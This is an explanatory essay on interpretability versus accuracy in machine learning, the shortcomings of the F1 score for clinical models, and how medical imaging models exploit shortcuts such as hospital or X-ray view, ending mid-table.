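# Interpretability versus Predictive Performance: Can Accuracy Scores Alone Justify Using Opaque Models?

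## What do interpretability and predictive performance mean?

In machine learning, a model's predictive performance is how often or how closely its outputs match the correct answers on cases not used to build it. Its interpretability is how well a person can follow how it gets from an input to an output. Anyone with the data can recompute a performance score, but interpretability has no agreed unit, and researchers still disagree about what the word means. A hospital, bank or court choosing between models may therefore have little besides performance scores on which to base its choice.

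### How a model gets its score

Most models that help make decisions about people are built with supervised learning. A developer collects labelled cases, for which the right answer is already known, such as scans with a confirmed diagnosis or old loans with their repayment records. The developer sets some of these aside as a held-out test set. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels of the remaining cases. Finally, the developer runs the finished model on the test set and counts the errors. The test cases must be kept out of training because a model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce its training labels almost perfectly and still fail on new cases.

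*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes two projects from the 1970s in which the statistician Leo Breiman, then working as a consultant, tested models on data held back from training. In one, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in compounds, a hint that they might be toxic, without paying a chemist to study each mass spectrum (a record of the fragments a compound breaks into under bombardment). Breiman randomly split 30,000 compounds of known structure into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing, and built a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the spectrum. It correctly classified 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without. The other project forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles, using five years of readings for training and the next two for testing. The forecasts produced too many false alarms in the test,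 and Breiman considered the project a failure.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what such a test establishes. The developer measures the empirical error, the average loss over the $n$ test cases:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ the input for case $i$, $y_i$ its correct label, and $\ell$ a rule that assigns a penalty to each mistake. The developer wants to know the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, which is the average over all the cases the same source could produce. The measured error is a good estimate of this if the test cases had no influence on the model, are independent draws from a single fixed population, and are numerous enough. An accuracy of 95% has a sampling margin of about 0.6 percentage points either way with 5,000 test cases, and about four points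 with 100. The population condition is harder to check than the number of cases. Breiman's 95%, for example, carries over only to compounds like the ones in his database.

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" the field depends on. He also reports that when researchers run well-known image models on a new dataset, the models' ranking largely holds but their accuracies change, even if the two datasets are similar. A stable ranking helps a researcher who wants to know which design is better, but it is less useful to a hospital that needs to know how many patients the model will get wrong.

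Developers can choose among many scores. For yes-or-no classifiers, they often report an F-score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of truly positive cases that the model flags. All of these scores are calculated from only predictions and correct labels, so they don't depend on what is inside $f$.

### Readable models and opaque ones

Some models are simple enough to calculate by hand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a scorecard used to screen patients for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. A doctor adds up the points and refers anyone who scores more than 1 for a diagnostic test.

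| Patient's characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | a further 2 |
| Female | −6 |

A reader can work out every result this card can give in a few minutes. A man screens positive if he has any one of the listed risk factors. A woman screens positive if she is over 60 and hypertensive, or if she has one of those two risk factors and a body mass index of at least 40. A doctor who thinks this is too strict for women can object before anyone is screened.

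A neural network that reads scans is arithmetic too. It multiplies the input values by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the output to the next layer, which repeats the process. But the network may have millions of weights, and someone with the file could print every one and still not know which scans it will flag, because a single weight seldom corresponds to anything like "aged 60 or over". Much smaller models can also be hard to follow. In a random forest, a method Breiman developed, perhaps a hundred decision trees vote on the answer. Each tree is readable, but he called untangling their combined vote a "Herculean task".

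These models are opaque because they are complicated. Others are opaque because someone keeps them secret, and Rudin and colleagues count both as black boxes. Their example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether a person will reoffend and influences bail, parole and sentencing decisions across the United States. Nobody outside the company that designed it knows the formula. Publishing the formula would make the model transparent if the formula is short, but publishing the weights of a large network would not help most people understand it. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, adds technical illiteracy as another source of opacity. A person who has never learned to read code or statistics gains little from seeing either, so a model that its engineers understand can still be opaque to a defendant whose bail depends on it.

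### What "transparent" can mean

Lipton (2018) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. He distinguished three possible meanings of "transparent model".

The strictest of these is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and step through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. The sleep apnea card passes easily. For other models, size matters more than type. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails, as does a very deep decision tree, and Lipton points out that a compact neural network could be easier to follow than either. Even size is ambiguous, because a tree too large for anyone to take in may still need only a few steps from root to leaf for any one patient.

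Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Nobody has to hold the whole model in mind, but each input, parameter and calculation should have a meaning that a person can put into words, as when a branch of a decision tree is labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". These descriptions can still mislead. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. This is probably because people in those groups get vaccinated more often and also catch flu more easily, so vaccination looks harmful in a model that leaves the groups out.

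Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the trained model. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks, whose training methods worked well for reasons researchers did not understand. He also notes that humans are not transparent in any of these senses.

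Each sense of interpretability admits different models. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) sorted a dozen supposedly interpretable methods by the sense that fits each best. They put decision trees under simulatability, linear and additive models (which sum one curve per input) under decomposability, and k-nearest neighbours under algorithmic transparency. K-nearest neighbours labels a new case by a vote among the most similar training cases. That procedure can be stated in one sentence, but the model consists of the entire training set. The literature calls both this model and a five-line scorecard interpretable, though they have very little in common.

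Transparency in any of these senses is a property of the model itself. A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, perhaps by highlighting part of an image or listing similar past cases. This lets the developer keep the opaque model and whatever accuracy it has. But Billa and colleagues warn that the explanation is an approximation and may not match how the model reached its decision, while a model that is interpretable by design is its own exact explanation. Lipton compares post hoc explanations to the reasons people give for their choices, which may come from a different process than the one that produced the choice.

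### Why there is no agreed measure

Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, chosen to suit the field of use, that make it easier for people to understand. In their formulation the developer looks for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\text{Loss}(f, z_i) \;+\; C\cdot\text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

where the $z_i$ are the training cases and $C$ sets how much extra error the developer will accept for a more readable model. Hard limits can go on top, such as a ban on coefficients that are not small whole numbers. The difficulty is in the penalty. For a decision tree it might count the leaves, and for a scorecard the lines. For photographs, counting inputs makes no sense, since hardly anyone would find an image classifier easier to understand because it looked at only a few pixels. Rudin and colleagues doubt that a single best definition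 exists and do not think one is necessary. Performance has dozens of metrics as well, they argue, and people pick the one that suits the problem.

Interpretability is harder to compare across types of model than predictive performance. Accuracy and the F-score may rank two classifiers differently, but each can score both on one scale, regardless of model type. The number of leaves in a tree and the number of coefficients in a regression can't be compared in this way as measures of interpretability, because they count different things. Billa and colleagues found no objective way to compare interpretability across types of model, so they used proxies such as tree size within each type and compared their interpretable models mainly by how well they predict.

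Interpretability can also be defined relative to a user. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) write that the formal conditions for interpretability remain "an open question", and they propose conditions for a particular user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. The model must use each concept in the user's sense of it, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them only in ways the user can manage, which excludes a rule with a thousand clauses. These conditions are more precise than most earlier ones, but a model that meets them for a cardiologist may fail them for her patient, which the proposal allows by design.

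### Two cultures, two goals, two questions

In his 2001 paper, Breiman mainly attacked his own profession, statistics. He pictured nature as a box that turns inputs $x$ into responses $y$ by an unknown process. Statisticians of the "data modeling" culture, by his estimate 98% of the field, begin by assuming a form for that process, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They estimate the weights, check whether the data are compatible with the assumed form, and interpret the weights as findings about nature. Members of the "algorithmic modeling" culture treat the process as unknown. They look for any function that predicts $y$ from $x$ and judge it by its accuracy on held-out data.

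Breiman was bothered by how easily people using data models could mistake a conclusion about the model for a conclusion about the world. He recalled a study of sex discrimination in university salaries that regressed pay on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient on gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. He thought the analysts had concentrated on the model and neglected the problem, including whether their data could answer the question at all.

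Breiman named two goals for analyzing data: prediction, which means working out what the response will be to future inputs, and information, which means learning how nature connects inputs to responses. He thought accurate models were the best source of information, and wrote, "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) groups him with Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, for whom prediction was the important goal and understanding was not central. That description suits Vapnik better than Breiman, who wanted information as well as prediction.

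The statisticians who replied in the same journal doubted that predictive success should count for so much. David Cox accepted that a black box may be the better choice for short-term forecasts of floods or the economy, where the future resembles the data. But people often want predictions for changed conditions, such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. He thought such predictions became more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Bradley Efron observed that the post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, while the ultimate goal of most statistical surveys is to identify causes. Looking back after 25 years, Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the debate left out a third option, models that are chosen for accuracy on held-out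 data and also built for people to read.

Breiman's two goals lead to two questions about justification. One is what justifies acting on a model's output, for example by sending a patient for tests, refusing a loan or keeping someone in jail. A test score is direct evidence on this question, but people dispute whether it can be enough. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, think that knowing why a model behaves as it does can matter as much as measuring what it does. They add that interpretation methods must first meet scientific standards by producing reproducible, falsifiable claims.

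The other question is what justifies drawing conclusions about the world from a model's structure. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, treat this as a separate step from understanding the model. They use "interpretability" for a grasp of the model's structure and "explainability" for the link between that structure and existing scientific knowledge, and they note that interpretability without explainability is fairly common. (Many other researchers use "explainability" for post hoc explanation, which causes a good deal of confusion.) The sleep apnea card, for example, subtracts six points for being female. If the card has done well in tests on patients like a clinic's own, the clinic has a reason to use it, including that deduction. Whether women are really less prone to the disorder is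 a separate question. The deduction might reflect biology, or it might reflect doctors' decisions about which women to refer to a sleep clinic, and no one can determine which by studying the card more closely.

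## What does an F-score measure, and what does it leave out?

A clinic deciding whether to rely on a model will often see the model's test results reduced to a single F-score, which holds less information than the four underlying counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

### From four counts to one score

The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses it to illustrate 32 performance measures, with data on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Because ADNEX gives a probability rather than a yes or no, someone has to choose a threshold above which surgeons plan the more extensive operation. Experts often recommend 10%. At that threshold the women fall into four groups,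 and a table of these groups is called a confusion matrix.

| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (10% or higher) | 414 true positives (TP) | 164 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives (FN) | 296 true negatives (TN) |

An F-score combines precision and recall. Precision, $P = TP/(TP+FP)$, is the share of flagged women who have malignant tumours (414 of 578, or 0.72). Recall, $R = TP/(TP+FN)$, is the share of women with malignant tumours whom the model flags (414 of 434, or 0.95). Doctors call recall "sensitivity" and pair it with specificity, the share of women without malignant tumours whom the model does not flag (296 of 460, or 0.64).

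Precision and recall are each easy to maximise alone. A model that flags everyone has perfect recall, and one that flags only its single surest case will probably have perfect precision. The F1 score combines the two with a harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{R}} = \frac{2}{\frac{TP+FP}{TP}+\frac{TP+FN}{TP}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

For ADNEX this comes to 828/1,012, or 0.82. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a model can't score well by flagging everyone when a disease is rare. If 5% of people have the disease, flagging everyone gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of these is 0.53, but the F1 is 0.10.

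The weighted form has a parameter $\beta$ for the importance of recall relative to precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP+\beta^2 FN+FP}$$

Setting $\beta = 2$ makes a missed case count four times as much as a false alarm in the F-score's denominator. Few researchers do this. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) reports that a search of the medical database PubMed found 13,531 records for "F1 score" and 88 for "F2 score".

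### A measure made for document search

The F-score comes from information retrieval, the study of how to find documents in large collections. The computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen derived it in *Evaluation*, a chapter of his 1979 textbook *Information Retrieval*, in the form $E = 1 - F$. According to *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023), the name came about by accident when organisers of a 1992 conference on extracting information from text took it from a different function in the same book.

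The F-score excludes true negatives, which makes sense for document search. Someone looking for twenty relevant papers gains nothing from the millions of irrelevant ones that the search engine correctly left out. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) points out that a developer may not want an arbitrarily large number of true negatives to inflate the score. The same problem arises when matching records between databases. If two registers list the same 10,000 people, there are 100 million possible pairs and only 10,000 true matches, so a program that never declares a match is 99.99% accurate but has an F1 of zero.

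Van Rijsbergen also justified the harmonic mean by assuming that a user who gives up some precision for more recall will be less and less willing to repeat the trade. Christen and colleagues note that the geometric mean fits this assumption too, so they consider the choice arbitrary. Van Rijsbergen himself wrote that his framework did not lead to a unique measure.

In medicine, the true negatives are healthy people who avoided an unnecessary operation or biopsy. Christen and colleagues construct two classifiers, each tested on 300 positive and 700 negative cases, that have the same F1 of 0.77 even though one clears 98% of the negative cases and the other 86%. They conclude that the F-measure suits a problem only if there is clear evidence that errors on one class don't matter. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calls it "based on a mistake" and unsuitable in most contexts.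 That seems too strong for document search, where the F-measure's assumptions are reasonable. But its use has spread well beyond search. Assel and Vickers found fewer than 100 medical papers mentioning it in 2013 and nearly 3,000 in 2023.

### The same model at a different prevalence

Suppose a test has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and a clinic uses it on 10,000 people, 5% of whom have the disease. The test finds 400 of the 500 sick people and wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 healthy ones, so its F1 is 800/(800 + 950 + 100), or 0.43. A specialist hospital then uses the same test on 10,000 patients, half of whom have the disease. This gives 4,000 true positives, 500 false positives and 1,000 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.84. The test's recall and specificity are the same in both places, but its F1 nearly doubles because the hospital has fewer healthy people to flag by mistake.

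With prevalence $\pi$, recall $R$ and specificity $S$, the relationship is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi R}{\pi R + \pi + (1-\pi)(1-S)}$$

Precision depends on prevalence, which Van Rijsbergen called "generality", and his chapter gives the formula relating the two. This matters little when researchers compare systems on one collection of documents, but it makes comparing F1 scores from different hospitals close to meaningless unless the hospitals see similar proportions of sick patients.

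It also means that whether an F1 value is good depends on the prevalence. *Psychometric validation and predictive efficacy of a comprehensive depression risk model*, a study of undergraduates, treats an F1 above 0.9 as a sign of "excellent overall performance", though it also reports several other measures. A model that flags everyone has an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the prevalence. That is 0.10 at a prevalence of 5%, 0.67 at 50%, and above 0.9 once about 82% of cases are positive.

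The F-score also depends on which class the developer calls positive. In the clinic with 5% prevalence, the same test results would give an F1 of 0.94 instead of 0.43 if they treated healthy people as the positive class.

### What the score assumes about costs

Even on a single test set, two models with the same F1 can have very different consequences. For example, in a population of 10,000 with 500 actual positives, the two models could make different kinds of errors.

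| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 300 |
| False positives | 300 | 100 |
| False negatives | 100 | 200 |
| Precision | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Cost if a miss is as bad as ten false alarms | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| Cost if a false alarm is as bad as ten misses | 3,100 | 1,200 |

Model A is much better if the disease is a treatable cancer and the follow-up is a blood test, but model B is probably better for deciding whose bank account to freeze. The F1 score doesn't reflect this difference because its calculation leaves out how much harm each kind of error does.

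The score still implies a weight for misses relative to false alarms, since A and B are equally good only if one miss is as bad as two false alarms. In general, two models with the same F1 on the same cases are equally good when a miss is as bad as $2/F_1 - 1$ false alarms. That is four false alarms at an F1 of 0.4 and about 1.2 at 0.9. The relative weight of a miss therefore falls as models improve, although a missed cancer is just as harmful to the patient.

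Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, a paper published in 2018, found the same problem by a different route. They showed that the F1 is also a weighted arithmetic average of recall and precision:

$$F_1 = pR + (1-p)P, \qquad p = \frac{TP+FN}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The recall weight $p$ depends on the classifier's errors. It is 500/1,200, or 0.42, for model A and 500/900, or 0.56, for model B. Comparing A and B by F1 therefore applies a different standard to each, which Christen and colleagues liken to measuring with an elastic ruler.

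The F1 can be defended on the grounds that nobody has to read it as an arithmetic average, and that van Rijsbergen wanted the trade-off between precision and recall to shift. This defence is fair if a user really does become less willing to trade one for the other, but it fails where the costs come from outside the model, as with biopsies and missed cancers. Hand and Christen propose setting each model's threshold so that all of them flag the same number of cases. The weights are then the same for every model, and the model that finds the most true positives has the highest F1.

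### Thresholds, probabilities, subgroups and chance

An F1 score describes a model at one threshold. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall and usually lowers precision, so a developer can change the F1 without changing the model. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should come from the medical decision. Doctors who use a 10% threshold for extensive ovarian surgery accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour they treat. The clinicians consulted about ADNEX gave thresholds for this operation ranging from 5% to 40%.

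The F1 counts estimated risks of 11% and 95% the same way if both are above the threshold, although the difference would matter to a patient deciding about surgery. Those probabilities can be trusted only if they are well calibrated, meaning that they agree with observed frequencies. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, notes that threshold-based scores such as the F1 give no information about calibration. The F1 would not reveal, for example, that there were 23% more malignant tumours among the 894 women than ADNEX's probabilities implied.

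Van Calster and colleagues then adjusted ADNEX's probabilities to fit the data better. This improved every measure that reaches its maximum only when the probabilities are correct, but markedly worsened the F1, accuracy and most other summary scores at the 10% threshold. The adjustment raised many estimates, so more women crossed the threshold, resulting in fewer missed cancers and more false alarms. That can be worthwhile at a 10% threshold, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm, but the F1 fell because it doesn't include that weighting.

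A pooled score can also hide unequal treatment. If model A's 500 positive cases are half men and half women, it could find 240 of the men and 160 of the women. Its overall recall would still be 0.80, but it would miss 4% of the men and 36% of the women. Reporting an F1 for each group only partly solves the problem, because groups with different prevalence get different F1 scores even when the model's recall and specificity are the same for both. Recall, specificity and a calibration plot for each group are more useful. Van Calster and colleagues plot calibration by menopausal status for this reason.

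Splitting the test data into subgroups also leaves fewer cases for calculating each score. With 1,000 test cases and a prevalence of 5%, recall depends on 50 people, and a measured recall of 0.80 has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 11 percentage points. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class. They recalculated the ADNEX F1 of 0.82 on 1,000 random resamples of the data and estimated an interval of 0.79 to 0.84, an uncertainty that the score alone does not show.

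### What AUC, the Matthews coefficient and net benefit add

Unlike the F-score, the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and ADNEX's is 0.91. Because the AUC compares pairs, it doesn't change with the proportion of sick patients, provided the patients within each group stay similar. But it depends only on rank, so dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, even though a woman almost certain to have cancer would get an estimate below 1%.

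Experts disagree about how much weight the AUC deserves. Christen and colleagues say that researchers should never use it to compare classifiers, because it in effect averages over thresholds using a different weighting for each model. Van Calster and colleagues do not consider it misleading and recommend reporting it. The positions are closer than they sound, since Van Calster and colleagues agree that the AUC clearly measures how well a model ranks patients but that no value of it shows a model to be useful.

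The Matthews correlation coefficient brings back the true negatives. It is the correlation between the model's yes-or-no outputs and the correct labels:

$$MCC = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Suppose models A and B had made the same errors in a population with only 500 healthy people instead of 9,500. Model A would have wrongly flagged 60% of them and model B 20%. Their F1 scores would still be equal, but their Matthews coefficients would be 0.22 and 0.41. In the original population, both coefficients are 0.66. The Matthews coefficient therefore takes into account the true negatives that F1 ignores, but it still doesn't reflect how serious each kind of error is.

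Costs enter with net benefit. The user first chooses a threshold probability $p_t$, the lowest risk at which they would act. For $N$ patients,

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The last fraction is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a true positive. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the fraction is 1/10 (a threshold of about 9%). Model A then has a net benefit of 0.037 and model B 0.029, so A does as much good as finding 370 cases per 10,000 people with no false alarms, and B as much as finding 290. If a false alarm is instead as bad as ten misses, both net benefits are negative, at −0.26 for A and −0.07 for B. Flagging nobody would then do less harm than either model (500 on the scale used above), so the best option is to use neither, which a comparison of F1 scores would not show.

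Assel and Vickers used net benefit to check how the F1 score ranks four hypothetical cancer tests at a prevalence of 20%. They assumed that doctors would perform up to ten biopsies to find one cancer.

| Recall | Specificity | F1 | Net benefit at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.111 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.144 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.48 | 0.146 |
| 99% | 47% | 0.48 | 0.151 |

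The test that misses 40% of cancers has the highest F1, but its net benefit is no higher than that of doing a biopsy on everyone. Moving from the test with 90% recall to the one with 95% means 900 more biopsies per 10,000 people and 100 more cancers found. That is nine extra biopsies per extra cancer found, which is within the limit the doctors accepted.

Changing $\beta$ only partly solves the problem. At this prevalence, $\beta = 3$ ranks the tests correctly, but at 12.5% it still favours the test with 99% recall, even though that test now requires about 11 extra biopsies for each additional cancer it finds. Assel and Vickers conclude that nobody can sensibly fix $\beta$ in advance. They were looking for cases where the F-score fails, so their examples don't show how often it fails, but the examples undermine any general claim that it measures clinical value.

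Net benefit also has a weakness, because someone must supply the threshold. Hand and Christen report that doctors find it very difficult to balance the two kinds of error. Assel and Vickers answer that a doctor who can't say at what risk they would do a biopsy can't use a risk estimate anyway. They are mostly right, and doctors who disagree about the threshold can use a decision curve, which plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, to look up the net benefit at their own.

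Van Calster and colleagues judged all 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be "proper", meaning that on average no model with wrong probabilities can beat one with the correct probabilities. It should also either assess only statistical performance or correctly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria, fourteen met one, and only the F1 met neither. The researchers recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition. The version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same verdict on the F1 and the same recommendations. Vickers co-wrote both this guidance and the cancer-test paper, and he helped introduce decision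 curves in 2006, so the two papers are not independent endorsements of net benefit. The guidance does not cover tasks such as finding lesions in a scan, where there is no clear way to count true negatives.

### How evaluation choices changed a pneumonia benchmark

Real results can depend on these choices as much as the invented results do. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) took eight image networks that other developers had trained on other images and trained them further on a widely used public collection of children's chest X-rays, labelled as normal or pneumonia. They tested the networks on the collection's official test set, which had 618 images after they removed duplicates, and averaged each network's results over three runs.

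The F1 scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. A program that labelled every child as sick would get about 0.77, because 62.5% of the official test images show pneumonia. The network with the highest AUC, 0.974, had an F1 of 0.898 but wrongly flagged 37% of the healthy children. Another had an F1 of 0.88 and wrongly flagged 44%.

Vangala and colleagues then froze the networks' existing weights and trained only a final layer, which changed the ranking. With frozen weights, DenseNet-121 had the highest F1 and ResNet-50 came sixth, the reverse of their positions after full training. Changing only the decision threshold, from the default of 0.5 to one chosen on separate validation images, shifted balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) by an average of 0.090, more than the 0.060 gap on that measure between the best and worst of the eight networks.

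Their broader claim, that the training policy matters more than the choice of network, is less well supported. They give the spread in AUC across the eight networks as 0.026 and the average effect of full training as 0.044. However, the AUCs they list run from 0.893 to 0.974, a spread of 0.081. By those figures, the choice of network matters more than the average effect of training, though one network's AUC changed by 0.103. The result for thresholds is sound, and so is their warning about small differences, because the margin of error on a single AUC was about ±0.02.

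Adjustments made on one set of images also carried over poorly to another. When Vangala and colleagues recalibrated the probabilities on the validation images, the average calibration error on the official test set fell only from 0.172 to 0.169, and it rose in 9 of 26 runs. Thresholds chosen on the validation images gave a balanced accuracy of 0.787, compared with 0.870 for thresholds improperly chosen using the test labels.

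### What no score from the same test set can repair

In the pneumonia study, Vangala and colleagues gave one model only properties of the X-ray image files, such as their dimensions, size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 on held-out parts of the training collection but 0.496 on the official test set, no better than guessing. Evidently someone had stored or processed the normal and pneumonia images differently in the training collection. This difference is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the task is meant to measure. The experiment shows that a researcher who pooled all the images and split them again at random, as some earlier studies did, could get an excellent score from a model that had no information about the lungs. It doesn't show that the image networks used the shortcut.

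A better metric, such as F1 or the Matthews coefficient, would not have exposed that model, because nearly all its answers in the training collection were correct and those scores would have been excellent too. All these scores depend only on outputs and labels, so two models that give the same outputs for every test case get the same scores, even if one relies on the lungs and the other on file size.

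An F-score also depends on the accuracy of the labels. If radiologists' labels systematically miss an early form of a disease, a model that misses it too isn't penalized, but a model that detects it is, because its detections count as false positives. Recalculating metrics on the same test set also can't show how a model performs on kinds of patients who aren't in it. Researchers found that ADNEX underestimated risks by testing it on women recruited between 2015 and 2019, after the collection of its training data had ended in 2012. Such external validation requires new data, and finding out whether patients do better when doctors use the model requires a trial.

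Van Rijsbergen's chapter states the underlying assumption that a method that does well under many experimental conditions is likely to do well in operation, where nobody knows the right answers in advance. He called this a general assumption of his field, but it concerns systems tested under many conditions, whereas a single F-score comes from one.

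## How can a model score well for the wrong reasons?

A held-out test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains the same shortcuts, such as the file properties in the pneumonia collection that Vangala and colleagues studied. A model that relies on a shortcut scores worse only on data where the shortcut is missing or reversed.

### How training picks up a shortcut

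Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) created this situation on purpose in *Stable but Wrong*. They used 433 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection from a hospital in Valencia, Spain. About half showed an enlarged heart and the rest were normal. The X-ray beam can enter the chest from the front (the AP view) or the back (the PA view). For training, they chose only AP images of enlarged hearts and only PA images of normal ones. They did not alter any image or label.

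Nothing in this sample indicates whether the labels describe hearts or views. Suppose a model ignores the heart and calls every AP image "enlarged". If $Y$ is the diagnosis and $S$ is the diagnosis that goes with the view, then

$$\text{Accuracy} = P(S = Y)$$

If a model predicts the diagnosis from the view alone, its accuracy is the share of images in which the two match, so it depends entirely on which images are in the data. In the training sample that accuracy is 100%, and no method of reading the heart could score higher. It is also 100% in any test set selected in the same way.

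The trained network was 97.9% accurate on validation images with the same pairing, but 39.6% accurate on 53 held-out real images with the pairing reversed.

| Diagnosis and view | Training images | Test images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, AP | 143 | 29 | 100% |
| Normal, PA | 132 | 28 | 96.4% |
| Enlarged heart, PA | 0 | 25 | 40.0% |
| Normal, AP | 0 | 28 | 39.3% |

A model that used only the view would have scored 0% on the reversed images, so this network must have used something else as well. Using the view as a shortcut may not explain all of the lost accuracy. The heart looks larger in an AP image because it lies further from the detector, so even a model that measured heart size would lose some accuracy on the reversed images. Zhang, Ren and colleagues offer the experiment only as an illustration, and the perfect pairing does not exist in PadChest as a whole.

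In ordinary data, a shortcut usually matches the label only some of the time, and a model learns to combine it with real signs of disease in whatever way reduces the error. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, used three image collections to compare several methods for preventing models from relying on shortcuts. In one collection, the task was to find fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex. They found that how heavily models relied on a shortcut depended on how strongly it correlated with the label in the training data.

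### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Shortcuts can also occur in data without anyone putting them there. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images did. They trained networks on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images and both sets combined, then measured the AUC on images not used in training.

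| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A developer with data from NIH and Mount Sinai would probably have reported the score of 0.931. But within either hospital, the network with that score was no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones than a network trained only on that hospital's data. Its advantage came from comparing patients from different hospitals, where knowing the hospital is nearly enough to rank them correctly.

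The size of this effect is easy to work out. In the two collections together, 91.5% of the images with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai and 79.9% of those without it come from NIH. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher risk than every NIH image. A random pair of one image with pneumonia and one without is then in the right order whenever the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. Pairs from the same hospital are ties, which count as half:

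$$\text{AUC} = 0.915 \times 0.799 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.915 \times 0.201 + 0.085 \times 0.799) \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ran such a model on their test images.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was causing the problem, the researchers built five samples. Each had 10,000 patients from every hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

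| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
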